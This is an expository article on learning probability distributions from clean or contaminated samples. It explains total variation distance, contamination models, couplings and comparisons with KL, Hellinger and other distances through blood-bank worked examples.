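# Total variation distance as the loss for distribution learning, and how it turns contamination budgets into error bounds

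## Learning a distribution from samples, clean or contaminated

Distribution learning, which statisticians usually call density estimation, is the task of estimating a whole probability distribution from random samples. In the basic set-up, a learner is any rule that takes n independent samples from an unknown distribution p and outputs a distribution. The output is good if it is close to p in total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

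A random sample can mislead, so a learner can't be expected to succeed every time. The standard definition therefore sets an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, and requires the error to be at most ε with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample. *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable* (Afzali, Ashtiani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition but writes α and β instead of ε and δ. Notation varies a lot between papers.

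A blood bank wants to know how its donors divide among the groups O, A, B and AB, so it records the groups of n donors and reports the sample frequencies. For k categories, the total variation error of this method, averaged over repeated samples, is at most ½√(k/n). With four groups and 10,000 donors that comes to 0.01, so a typical sample misjudges the probability of even the worst event ("the donor is O or B", say) by about one percentage point or less. Halving the error takes four times as many donors. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer, 2020) gives the general rule that on the order of k/ε² samples suffice for error ε, and no other method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. A folklore theorem, stated in *Efficient average-case population recovery in the presence of insertions and deletions* (2019), multiplies the sample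 size by log(1/δ) to keep the probability of failure below δ. Reducing that probability from one in ten to one in a thousand therefore only triples the bound.

### Why the learner needs a class

The blood bank knew before testing any donors that there are four blood groups. It therefore assumed a distribution class, which is a known set of distributions that contains p. Here the class consists of all possible splits among four categories. Other common classes are all Gaussians (bell curves), all mixtures of two Gaussians, or a finite list of N candidates.

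Without some such assumption, no sample size is enough. The argument in Lechner and Ben-David's *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* (2023) is easiest to follow with lottery tickets. Suppose a drum holds an unknown half of 4,000 numbered tickets, and the learner makes 1,000 draws with replacement. The learner must output the distribution of the draws, which is uniform over the 2,000 tickets in the drum.

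The learner has seen at most 1,000 different tickets, so at least half of the drum's tickets remain unseen. A second drum of 2,000 tickets could share only the seen tickets with the real one. Both drums produce the observed draws with the same probability, so the data give no reason to prefer either. But the two distributions are at least 1/2 apart in TV, because the unseen tickets make up at least half of one drum and do not occur in the other. Whatever the learner outputs, its errors on the two drums must add up to at least 1/2, so they average at least 1/4. Averaging over all possible drums shows that some drum gives an expected error of at least 1/4. By the same argument, for any n, a learner with n draws cannot guarantee an expected error below 1/4 when the drum holds 2n of 4n possible tickets.

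If the categories form an infinite list, the sample frequencies still approach any fixed p as n grows, but no number of samples fixed in advance guarantees a small error for every p. Cohen and colleagues instead compute an error bound from the sample itself. For a continuous quantity such as height, the error of the sample frequencies stays at its maximum of 1 for every n, because the observed values together have probability 0 under a smooth density.

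A class is learnable if, for every ε and δ, some sample size n(ε, δ) works for every p in the class. The smallest such size is the class's sample complexity. Some infinite classes are learnable from one sample. Afzali and colleagues mention the class of all distributions that put their whole mass on a single real number.

The words "for every ε" matter because a class can be learnable to one accuracy but not to a finer one. For example, one class contains the distributions that give probability 0.9 to zero and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over an unknown finite set of whole numbers. A learner that ignores the data and outputs the distribution that is always zero has an error of 0.1. But by the ticket argument, no fixed sample size is enough to get the error down to 0.0125 with a failure probability below 1/7. This does not happen in standard binary classification, where a single number,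 the VC dimension, determines which classes of yes/no rules are learnable. Lechner and Ben-David proved that no comparable dimension exists for distributions.

The same distinction explains an apparent clash between two results on privacy. Afzali and colleagues proved that every learnable class is learnable under differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's record barely affect the distribution of outputs. Bun and co-authors had earlier built a class that looked like a counterexample, but it can be learned only to a fixed error, so it is not learnable in the standard sense.

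### Realizable and robust learning

So far we have assumed that the samples come from a member of the class. This assumption, called the realizable setting, rarely holds exactly. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (Ben-David, Bie and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. Real measurements are only approximately Gaussian, for instance, and someone may deliberately inject false records.

Robust learning, also called agnostic learning, allows for this. The samples now come from a distribution r that need only be near the class, and the permitted error grows in proportion to the gap. Write η for the contamination budget, the fraction of probability mass (or of the sample) that may be corrupt. The guarantee then takes the form

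error at most αη + ε, with probability at least 1−δ,

where α, the approximation factor, is a constant that does not depend on η or on n.

With η = 0.05, α = 2 and ε = 0.01, up to 5% of the data may be corrupt, each percentage point of corruption can add two points of error, and the finite sample can add one more point. The error is therefore at most 2 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.11. If 45% of the blood bank's donors are truly group O, the learner's estimate is between 34% and 56%, and the same 11-point margin holds for every combination of blood groups.

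More data shrinks ε but does not change αη. Even with enough samples to bring ε down to 0.001, the bound is still 0.101. Some floor of this kind is unavoidable, since the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves that no algorithm, with any number of samples, can in general learn the clean distribution to an error much below η. When α = 2, the bound becomes trivial once η reaches one half, because TV never exceeds 1.

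The formula doesn't specify the target distribution or whether the learner knows η. A blood bank wants to learn the clean distribution p, but some papers measure the learner's error against r, the distribution it actually sampled. Since p and r differ by at most η, changing the target changes α by at most 1. In the usual formulation, the learner doesn't know η, and the bound must hold whatever the true contamination is. Ben-David and colleagues point out that one can convert a learner designed for a known η into one that doesn't need to know it.

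The value of α also depends on what the learner may output. A proper learner must return a member of the class or candidate list, while an improper one may return any distribution, such as a blend of two candidates. Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019), in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation*, showed that for finite lists the best possible factor is 3 for proper learners and 2 for improper ones, when error is measured against the distribution the samples come from. At η = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the error bounds are 0.16 and 0.11 respectively. Someone who needs to report a bell curve with a mean and a width may well accept the larger bound.

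### Three kinds of contamination

The budget limits how much of the data may be corrupt but not how the data is corrupted, which matters a great deal.

Additive contamination mixes stray records in with genuine ones, as when a technician forgets to delete test entries from the blood bank's database. Each record is genuine with probability 1−η and otherwise comes from a source the learner knows nothing about.

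Subtractive contamination removes records selectively. Suppose a nearby hospital recruits many of the AB donors before they reach the bank. AB then looks rarer than it is, and the other groups look more common. If records instead go missing regardless of blood group, the remaining records follow the same distribution as before, and the only effect is a smaller sample.

General contamination, or TV contamination, both removes a fraction η of the genuine mass and adds an equal amount of foreign mass. The distributions r that can arise this way are exactly those within TV distance η of p, which is one reason TV distance suits this kind of budget.

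Which kind of contamination is worst depends on the task. For estimating an average, *Introduction to Robust Statistics* treats added records as the harder problem, because a single extreme value can move the sample mean arbitrarily far, whereas deletions do much damage only if the sample already contained extreme values. For learnability in TV, subtraction is harder. Ben-David and colleagues proved that every class learnable from clean samples stays learnable under additive contamination, with error proportional to η, but that some learnable classes do not stay learnable under subtractive contamination, which may remove exactly the mass that distinguished the distributions.

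### Corruption before or after the draw

Papers on robustness usually attribute the errors to an adversary who knows the learner's method and picks the most harmful corruption that the budget allows, so that the bounds cover the worst case. A guarantee that holds against this adversary also covers accidental errors within the same budget, such as those of a forgetful technician.

An oblivious adversary changes p into r before sampling, and the learner then gets independent draws from r. An adaptive adversary reads the sample after it is drawn and then alters it. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.05, the oblivious adversary corrupts roughly 500 records, give or take a few dozen, and chance determines which ones. The adaptive adversary looks through all 10,000 and chooses the 500 whose alteration hurts the learner most.

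An adaptive adversary with a slightly larger budget is at least as strong as an oblivious one. *Lecture 2* (2025), a set of University of Washington course notes, shows this by pairing each draw from r with a draw from p so that the two differ with probability η. For any fixed c > 0, the number of differing pairs exceeds (1+c)η·n only with exponentially small probability, and otherwise an adaptive adversary allowed (1+c)η·n changes can reproduce the oblivious adversary's sample.

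The notes then treat the two models as essentially equivalent for more or less all results in the field. That seems fair for familiar classes, but it is not a theorem about all classes. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) used a class built by Ben-David and colleagues that is learnable when an oblivious adversary adds mass. They proved that it is not learnable when an adaptive adversary adds points. They describe the problem as somewhat contrived, and it needs a domain of unlimited size.

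### Where the problem comes from

Peter Huber introduced additive contamination in 1964, before the learning problem took its present form, in a paper on estimating the centre of a bell curve when a fraction of the observations comes from elsewhere. Statisticians still call this contamination model the Huber model. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits that paper with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of an approximately valid model. Huber wanted to estimate only the centre, not the whole distribution.

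Luc Devroye and his co-authors studied how to estimate the whole density, measuring error in L1 distance, which is twice the TV distance. The standard texts on this approach are Devroye and László Györfi's 1985 book and Devroye and Gábor Lugosi's 2001 book.

Computer scientists took up the task in the 1990s. In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) set out the version with a known class, independent draws, ε and δ, and required the learner to run in polynomial time. Their loss was Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than TV. It measures the extra bits used by a code designed for the wrong distribution, and they noted that a small divergence implies a small L1 distance. They also distinguished a generator, which produces fresh samples, from an evaluator, which computes the probability of a given outcome. For distributions produced by simple circuits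 of OR gates, they found an efficient way to learn a generator, even though computing the probabilities is intractable.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, asked whether a fast algorithm can find a member of a known class that is close in TV to the clean distribution after an adversary has corrupted a fraction η of the sample. For several high-dimensional classes, they gave the first efficient algorithms whose error does not grow with the dimension. The error is not always of the form αη + ε. It is of order η·log^{3/2}(1/η) for a Gaussian and √(η·log(1/η)) for independent coin flips with arbitrary biases. The coin-flip error is considerably larger than η when η is small.

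## Total variation distance and its equivalent definitions

Total variation distance has three formulas equivalent to its definition by events. Proofs about contaminated data switch between all four, often mid-argument.

Suppose the blood bank sorts donors into O, A and everything else, and compares two towns. Call the towns' distributions p and p′.

| Group | p | p′ | p − p′ | Smaller of the two |
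| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Other | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

### Events, densities and overlap

In symbols, the definition by events is

TV(p, p′) = the maximum over all events E of |p(E) − p′(E)|.

With three groups, there are eight possible events. "The donor is O" has probability 0.5 in one town and 0.4 in the other, a gap of 0.1. "O or A" also has a gap of 0.1 (0.8 against 0.7), while "O or other" has probability 0.7 in both towns. No event has a gap above 0.1, so the total variation distance is 0.1.

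The set S of outcomes that p makes more likely than p′, which here is just O, always has the largest gap, so there is no need to list the events. For any event E, the difference p(E) − p′(E) is the sum of p(x) − p′(x) over the outcomes x in E. Dropping outcomes outside S removes only zero or negative terms, and adding the rest of S contributes only positive ones, so no event has a larger difference than S. An event that p′ favours can't have a larger gap either, because its complement has the same gap in the other direction. S is called the Scheffé set or Yatracos set, and learners use such sets to choose between candidate distributions.

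The second formula is half the L1 distance:

TV(p, p′) = ½ Σ |p(x) − p′(x)|,

with an integral in place of the sum when p and p′ are densities. Both distributions add up to 1, so whatever p has in excess on S it must lack elsewhere. In the example p has 0.1 too much on O and 0.1 too little on "other". The sum of absolute differences counts that 0.1 twice, which is why the formula has a ½ in it.

The third is one minus the overlap:

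TV(p, p′) = 1 − Σ min(p(x), p′(x)).

At each outcome x, the smaller of the two probabilities is p(x) minus p's surplus there, if any. The surpluses add up to TV(p, p′), so the overlap is 1 − TV(p, p′), or 0.9 for the two towns.

### The optimal coupling

A coupling of p and p′ is a procedure for drawing a pair (X, Y) such that X on its own follows p and Y on its own follows p′. The two draws may depend on each other in any way. The fourth formula is

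TV(p, p′) = the smallest possible probability that X ≠ Y, over all couplings.

Drawing X and Y independently is one coupling, but a poor one for this purpose, because the two donors then have the same group with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.35 and differ 65% of the time.

Every coupling (X, Y) of p and p′ has X ≠ Y with probability at least TV(p, p′). For any event E, p(E) − p′(E) is the probability that X lands in E minus the probability that Y does. This is at most the probability that X lands in E and Y doesn't, which is at most the probability that X ≠ Y. Taking E = S gives the bound, since p(S) − p′(S) = TV(p, p′).

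The following coupling reaches that minimum. Write t for TV(p, p′).

1. With probability 1 − t, draw one outcome from the overlap, rescaled so that it adds up to 1, and use it for both X and Y.
2. Otherwise, draw X from the surplus of p over p′ and, separately, Y from the surplus of p′ over p, each rescaled in the same way.

For the two towns, step 1 happens 90% of the time and produces O, A or "other" with probabilities 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. Step 2 happens 10% of the time and always gives X = O and Y = "other". So X is O with probability 0.9 × 4/9 + 0.1 = 0.5, which matches p, and Y is "other" with probability 0.9 × 2/9 + 0.1 = 0.3, which matches p′.

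The same check works in general, because the overlap plus p's surplus is p and the overlap plus p′'s surplus is p′. In step 2, X and Y can't be equal, since no outcome is in surplus on both sides. They therefore differ with probability exactly t, which completes the proof. (If t is 0 or 1, only one of the steps ever happens.)

### What each form is for

The event form is a promise about yes-or-no questions, including those that nobody had thought of when the learner ran.

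Total variation distance also measures how well one can tell two sources apart. Suppose a fair coin flip selects one of the two towns, and a guesser sees the blood group of a random donor from it. The best strategy is to guess the first town if the donor is group O and the second town otherwise, which is right with probability ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.55. In general, the best success rate is ½(1 + t), where t is the distance, so the guesser does no better than chance when t = 0 and is always right when t = 1.

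The L1 form is useful for calculation because, with 20 categories, there are more than a million events but only 20 terms in the sum. Calculating it requires knowing both distributions, but a learner doesn't know both.

By the overlap form, any two distributions p and p′ at distance t < 1 share a component c of weight 1 − t, so p = (1−t)c + ta and p′ = (1−t)c + tb, where a is the rescaled excess of p over p′ and b is the rescaled excess of p′ over p. TV contamination turns p into p′ by replacing a with b.

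Coupling compares samples record by record. If we draw 10,000 optimally coupled pairs from the two towns, about 1,000 of them will differ, give or take a few dozen, and the rest will be identical. This pairing lets an adaptive adversary with a slightly larger budget imitate an oblivious one.

However, the matching records follow the common part, in which O has probability 4/9, rather than p, in which it has probability 1/2. Even a learner who could spot and delete every mismatched record would have a biased sample.

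### Three working rules

**Total variation distance is a metric.** It is symmetric, it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it obeys the triangle inequality, TV(p, p″) ≤ TV(p, p′) + TV(p′, p″). The triangle inequality holds because, for any event, the gap between its probabilities under p and p″ is at most the gap between p and p′ plus the gap between p′ and p″, and each of those is at most the corresponding distance. If a learner's output is within 0.06 of the sampled distribution r, and r is within 0.05 of the clean distribution p, then the output is within 0.11 of p.

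**Processing the data never increases the distance.** Suppose the bank applies the same procedure to records from both towns, without knowing which town a record came from. It might merge categories, round numbers, or add random noise. Couple the records optimally and run the procedure on X and Y with the same random choices. Whenever X = Y the results are equal too, so the results differ with probability at most t. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, derive the rule from coupling in this way. They add that a reversible procedure, such as converting centimetres to inches, leaves the distance unchanged. (Apply the rule once forwards and once backwards.)

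How much a procedure reduces the distance depends on what information it discards. Merging O with "other" gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 in both towns, so the distance falls to 0. Merging A with "other" keeps the distance at 0.1, because O still has probability 0.5 in one town and 0.4 in the other. Recording only whether an outcome belongs to S always preserves the distance, since S is the event with the largest gap. Kontorovich (2024) uses this in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* to reduce questions about arbitrary distributions to questions about coin flips.

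A learner is also a procedure applied to data, so if the distributions of two possible samples are at distance d, its probability of giving any particular answer differs by at most d between them.

**The mean of a bounded function moves by at most B times the distance.** Let f take values between 0 and B. In the optimal coupling, f(X) − f(Y) is zero except with probability t, and is never larger than B. Averaging gives

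|mean of f under p − mean of f under p′| ≤ B·t.

For example, if testing a donation costs between €0 and €40, the average cost in the two towns can differ by at most €4. The difference reaches the bound when f equals B on S and 0 elsewhere. Here, if only O donations cost money, at €40 each, the averages are €20 and €16. Bousquet and colleagues note that the largest gap in means over all functions with values between 0 and 1 is the total variation distance.

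The rule fails without a bound on f. Let p always produce 0, and let p′ produce 1,000,000 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The distance is only 0.01, but the means differ by 10,000.

### Two bell curves

Take two Gaussians with variance 1 whose means are Δ apart. The curves have the same shape, so they cross once, halfway between the means, and S is everything on one side of the crossing point. The Gaussian centred on that side gives S probability Φ(Δ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z. The other one gives it 1 − Φ(Δ/2). Subtracting,

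TV = 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1.

This is the probability that a standard Gaussian lands within Δ/2 of its centre. It is about 0.04 for Δ = 0.1, 0.38 for Δ = 1, 0.68 for Δ = 2 and 0.95 for Δ = 4. For small Δ it is close to 0.4Δ, because the region is a strip of width Δ under the top of the curve, where the height is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4.

The total variation distance between two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ depends only on Δ/σ, where Δ is the difference between their means. For example, if heights in two populations are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 7 cm and the means differ by a little under 0.9 cm, the distance is 0.05.

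The formula also holds in many dimensions when the two Gaussians have means μ and μ′ and the same covariance matrix Σ, with Δ = √((μ−μ′)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ−μ′)). An invertible linear map turns Σ into the identity, and a rotation then makes the means differ in only one coordinate. Neither step changes the distance. The other coordinates contribute nothing because they are independent of that one and have the same distribution under both Gaussians.

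When the covariances differ, Devroye and colleagues give bounds that are correct up to a constant factor. For equal means, the distance is at most 1.5 times √(Σλᵢ²), where λᵢ is the relative difference in variance along the i-th axis, for a suitable choice of axes. So if the variance is off by 1% in each of 100 independent directions, the distance is at most 0.15. The constants are loose. For one-dimensional Gaussians with variances 1 and 1.1, the bound is also 0.15, but the true distance is about 0.023.

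### How distance grows with the sample

The comparisons so far have been between single draws, but a learner sees n draws. Let TVₙ be the total variation distance between the distribution of n independent draws from p and that of n independent draws from p′.

Couple the first draw from p with the first draw from p′ optimally, then the second with the second, and so on, each pair independently of the rest. All n pairs match with probability (1−t)ⁿ. The two samples therefore differ with probability 1 − (1−t)ⁿ, and since this is one valid coupling,

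TVₙ ≤ 1 − (1−t)ⁿ ≤ nt.

The last step holds because the chance that at least one pair differs is at most the sum of the n individual chances. Kontorovich starts from the two-draw version, a + b − ab, which also holds when the distances a and b are unequal.

The bound 1 − (1−t)ⁿ is exact when p′ adds mass only where p has none. Suppose p never produces a certain rare blood type, while p′ produces it with probability 0.01 and otherwise follows p. In 100 records, the event "the rare type appears at least once" has probability 0 under p and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63 under p′. The distance between the samples is at least the difference between these probabilities, and the coupling shows that it is no larger. The cruder bound nt equals 1 here, so it gives no information.

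Gaussians behave very differently. A sample of n draws from a unit-variance Gaussian is a single point in n dimensions, and moving the mean by Δ moves every coordinate by Δ. The two n-dimensional means are then Δ√n apart, so

TVₙ = 2Φ(Δ√n/2) − 1,

which grows like √n until it gets close to 1. The table starts both pairs at a distance of 0.01 per draw, which for the Gaussians means Δ ≈ 0.025.

| n | New mass | Gaussians | nt, capped at 1 |
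| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.032 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 10,000 | almost 1 | 0.79 | 1 |

With 100 records, the best guesser identifies the source 82% of the time in the new-mass case and 55% of the time for the Gaussians. The Gaussians need about 5,200 records to reach 82%, which corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.63 between the distributions of the full samples. A single record of the rare type identifies the source, whereas a single Gaussian draw is weak evidence and the next may point the other way. Over n draws, the systematic part of that evidence grows like n and the random part like √n, so their ratio grows like √n.

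TVₙ can't grow much more slowly than this. Kontorovich proved that it is at least 0.1798 times the smaller of 1 and t√n for any pair of distributions at distance t, and *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) had a similar lower bound for small t. So t determines TVₙ only to within a factor of order √n, and Kontorovich showed that no bound based on t alone can do better, using two examples with t = 1/n. In the new-mass case, TVₙ always exceeds 0.63, while for two coins with heads probabilities ½ ± 1/(2n), it is at most 1/√n.

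A better estimate has to account for where the two distributions differ. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) gives one that is correct up to a constant factor for every pair. Each outcome has the score u = (p − p′)/(p + p′), which lies between −1 and 1 and reaches those limits when only one of the distributions can produce the outcome. Let S be the sum of the squared scores of n outcomes drawn from the equal mixture of p and p′. The estimate of TVₙ is the smaller of 1 and the average of √S.

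In the new-mass example almost every score is tiny, but the rare type scores −1, and one such draw is enough to make the sum large. In the Gaussian example nearly all the scores are small, and the root of a sum of n small squares grows like √n. For two coins with heads probabilities a and b, the formula reduces to the smallest of

1, n|a − b|, and √n·|a − b| / √((a + b)(2 − a − b)).

For a = 0, b = 0.01 and n = 100, this gives 0.71, while the true value is 0.63. For a = 0.495 and b = 0.505 with the same n, it gives 0.10, while the true value is 0.08.

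Computing the distance exactly is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions to a hard search problem) even for sequences of coin flips in which each coin may have its own bias, so nobody expects a simple exact formula that covers all cases. Approximating it to any desired precision is feasible in polynomial time. When all n draws come from the same distribution, only the counts matter. Once the counts are fixed, every ordering of the records has the same probability under both distributions, so Avital and colleagues can replace the list of donors with the tally of blood groups without changing the distance.

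Because TVₙ grows with n, a corrupted sample can be easy to distinguish from a clean one even when the contamination budget η is small. With η = 0.05 and 100 records, the bound 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ is already 0.994, and corruption that adds mass where the clean distribution has none attains it. We therefore can't infer from a small η alone that any learner that works on clean data will also work on corrupted data. Even so, on average 95 of the 100 records in the corrupted sample are identical to clean ones, and a robust learner has to limit the damage that the other five can do.

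## Why total variation is the usual loss, compared with other distances

Statisticians have many ways to measure the damage that corrupt records do to a learned distribution. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) compares ten metrics. Bousquet and colleagues chose total variation because it bounds the error on every event at once, doesn't depend on units, is a bounded metric, and has a value for every pair of distributions. They refer readers to the 2001 book by Devroye and Lugosi for a fuller comparison.

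These are the main rivals, with integrals in place of sums for densities:

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖r) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/r(x)), averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over outcomes drawn from p.
- Hellinger distance H(p, r) compares square roots of probabilities: H² = ½ Σ (√p(x) − √r(x))² = 1 − Σ √(p(x)r(x)). Some authors, including Gibbs and Su, leave out the ½, which makes H larger by a factor of √2.
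- L2 distance is the square root of Σ (p(x) − r(x))².
- Kolmogorov distance, for numerical outcomes, is the largest gap in the probability of any event of the form "the outcome is at most x".
- Wasserstein distance W(p, r) is the smallest possible average distance between X and Y, over all couplings of p and r.

### Every event at once

If a learner's output is within 0.02 of the target distribution p in TV, every probability computed from it is off by at most two percentage points. Devroye and Györfi (2002), in *Distribution and Density Estimation*, point out that a small squared L2 distance or KL divergence has no such obvious meaning for probabilities.

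Kolmogorov distance also has a direct meaning, but it covers far fewer events, only those of the form "at most x". Suppose one lottery draws uniformly from the even-numbered tickets between 1 and 1,000, and another draws uniformly from the odd-numbered ones. The probability of "at most x" differs between them by at most 1/500, which is the Kolmogorov distance. The total variation distance is 1, because you can tell from a single ticket which lottery it came from.

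*Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) puts such distances in a common form. Each is the largest difference, over a family of functions, between a function's mean under one distribution and its mean under the other. For TV, the family contains the indicator (1 for yes, 0 for no) of every event, and for Kolmogorov distance only the indicators of "at most x". For Wasserstein distance, it contains every function that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. Bousquet and colleagues note that their approximation factor of 2 for finite lists holds for any distance of this form whose functions take values between 0 and 1, so that factor is not a reason to prefer TV in particular.

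A small TV error guarantees more than a small Kolmogorov error, but it is harder to achieve. For any distribution p on the real line, the empirical distribution of n samples converges to p in Kolmogorov distance as n grows. In TV, Devroye and Györfi strengthen the lottery-ticket result by showing that for every learner there is a single distribution on which its error stays above 1/4 for all n. But if p has a density, however irregular, a histogram with suitably shrinking cells converges to p in TV.

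### Units and reference measures

Converting heights from centimetres to metres makes a density 100 times taller and 100 times narrower. The integral of the squared difference between two densities then grows 100-fold, so the L2 distance, which is its square root, grows 10-fold. The Wasserstein distance becomes 100 times smaller because it is a length. TV, KL and Hellinger distance stay the same, and so does Kolmogorov distance, because the conversion keeps the outcomes in order.

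L2 distance depends on the units because it needs a reference measure, a rule that assigns a size to each region of outcomes. Length is the natural choice on a line, but Bousquet and colleagues point out that there may be no such obvious choice for high-dimensional or more general outcomes. A contamination budget needs no reference measure, since 5% of the records is 5% in any units.

Invariance is also useful in practice. Devroye and Györfi describe mapping the real line to the interval from −1 to 1 with x/(1+|x|), estimating the density there, and transforming the estimate back, which leaves the TV error unchanged.

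### A bounded metric that always has a value

KL divergence fails both requirements, because its value depends on the order of its arguments and it violates the triangle inequality. Take coins with heads probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.14 from the 0.5 coin to the 0.25 coin and 0.09 from the 0.25 coin to the 0.1 coin, but 0.51 from the 0.5 coin to the 0.1 coin, which is more than the other two combined. Without the triangle inequality, robust learning can't bound the error against the clean distribution p by adding the distance between p and the sampled distribution r to the error against r.

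KL(p‖r) is infinite whenever p gives positive probability to an event that r rules out. Bousquet and colleagues therefore object that a learner who assumes nothing about the target can't be sure that KL(output‖target) is finite. If the order is reversed, the learner must use a model that gives some probability to everything. Even then, outcomes to which the model gives very little probability can dominate the loss.

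For example, suppose a rare blood type has probability 0.01, and a model gives it 10⁻⁹ but gets the relative proportions of the other types right. The TV error is 0.01, and the KL divergence from the truth to the model is 0.15. If the model gives the type 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead, the TV error barely changes, but the divergence rises to 2.2. The difference between these two models may matter to a gambler who bets on the model's odds, but it doesn't matter to someone planning next month's blood supply.

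Devroye and Györfi also report a theorem by Györfi, Páli and van der Meulen about distributions on the positive whole numbers. For every learner, there is such a distribution for which the divergence from the truth to the learner's estimate is infinite at every sample size, although the sample frequencies converge to the truth in TV.

Wasserstein and L2 distance are metrics but have no upper limit, and either can be infinite. Hellinger distance meets every requirement in this section, since it is a metric, lies between 0 and 1, is defined for every pair of distributions, and doesn't depend on units. The case for TV over Hellinger distance therefore depends on how each relates to events and contamination.

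### One per cent added, one per cent removed

Let p be the distribution of donors' ages at a blood bank, all between 18 and 70 with a mean of 44, and let r be the distribution after one of two changes. In the first, 1% of the records are foreign and show ages that no donor has, so r = 0.99p + 0.01q, where q is the distribution of the foreign ages. In the second, the bank loses the oldest 1% of its donors, so p = 0.99r + 0.01q, where q is the distribution of the lost ages.

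| Distance | 1% added | 1% removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hellinger | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| KL(r‖p) | infinite | 0.01005 |
| KL(p‖r) | 0.01005 | infinite |
| Kolmogorov | at most 0.01 | 0.01 |
| L2 | 0.01 × L2 distance from p to q | 0.01 × L2 distance from r to q |
| Wasserstein | 0.01 × W(p, q) | 0.01 × W(r, q) |

For TV, the event with the largest gap in probability is "the age is one of the foreign ones" in the first scenario and "the age is one of the lost ones" in the second. Each has probability 0.01 under one distribution and 0 under the other.

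Hellinger distance depends on the sum Σ √(p(x)r(x)). After the addition, r = 0.99p wherever p is positive, so the sum is √0.99 ≈ 0.99499. After the removal, r = p/0.99 on the surviving ages, which have total probability 0.99 under p, so the sum is 0.99/√0.99, which is also √0.99. In both cases, H² ≈ 0.0050 and H ≈ 0.071.

After the addition, p/r = 1/0.99 wherever p is positive, so KL(p‖r) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01005. KL(r‖p) is infinite because r gives positive probability to ages that are impossible under p. Removal swaps the roles of p and r, so KL(r‖p) is finite and KL(p‖r) is infinite.

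In the remaining rows, the difference between p and r is 0.01 times the difference between q and the distribution it was mixed with, so the distance between p and r is also 0.01 times the distance between those two. That second distance can be arbitrarily large. If every foreign record shows the age 71, the Wasserstein distance between p and r is 0.01 × 27 = 0.27 years. If a clerk instead types the birth year 1980 in the age field in those records, it is 0.01 × 1,936, or about 19 years. The L2 distance between densities has no upper limit either, since it grows as the foreign ages are concentrated in a narrower interval.

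The table shows why papers on robustness seldom state a budget in KL. A limit of 0.01 on KL(r‖p) would allow the bank to lose almost 1% of its donors but forbid even one impossible age in a million records. A limit on KL(p‖r) would allow the impossible ages but forbid losing all of any group, however small. If an adversary replaces 1% of the mass, both divergences are infinite, while TV is 0.01.

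### Moving between distances

Although KL is a poor loss for this problem, it is often the easiest quantity to calculate, and Pinsker's inequality converts it:

TV(p, r) ≤ √(KL(p‖r)/2).

To prove it, record only whether an outcome lies in S, the set where p exceeds r. This keeps TV the same and can't increase the divergence, so it is enough to check coins with heads probabilities a = p(S) and b = r(S). We need to show that KL(a‖b) − 2(a−b)² is never negative. It is 0 at b = a, and its derivative in b is

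(b − a)(1/(b(1−b)) − 4).

Since b(1−b) is at most 1/4, the second bracket is never negative. The expression therefore decreases as b rises to a and increases after that, so its minimum, at b = a, is 0.

The inequality is almost exact for coins with heads probabilities 0.51 and 0.50. Their KL divergence is 0.0002, which gives a bound of 0.01, equal to the true distance to two decimal places. The inequality is loose for the example in the table, where a divergence of 0.01005 gives a bound of 0.071. TV is symmetric, so the inequality also holds with KL(r‖p), and we can use whichever order gives the smaller bound.

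Pinsker's inequality gives no information once the KL divergence reaches 2, because its bound on TV is then at least 1. For that range, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), which gives 0.93 at KL = 2 and stays below 1 for every finite KL. TV does not bound KL in general, because two distributions at a TV distance of 0.01 can have infinite KL divergence.

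Hellinger distance has bounds in both directions:

H² ≤ TV ≤ √2·H.

The bounds H² ≤ TV ≤ √2·H both follow from the identity |p − r| = |√p − √r|·(√p + √r). The second factor is at least as large as the first, so replacing it with the first gives H² ≤ TV. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the product gives TV ≤ H√(2 − H²), which is at most √2·H.

A TV distance of 0.01 therefore allows a Hellinger distance anywhere from about 0.007 to 0.1. Two coins with heads probabilities 0.51 and 0.50 have a Hellinger distance of about 0.007, while moving all the mass of an outcome with probability 1% to a new outcome gives 0.1. A contamination budget of η allows a Hellinger distance of up to √η. With η = 0.0001, the TV distance is at most 0.0001, but the Hellinger distance can be 0.01.

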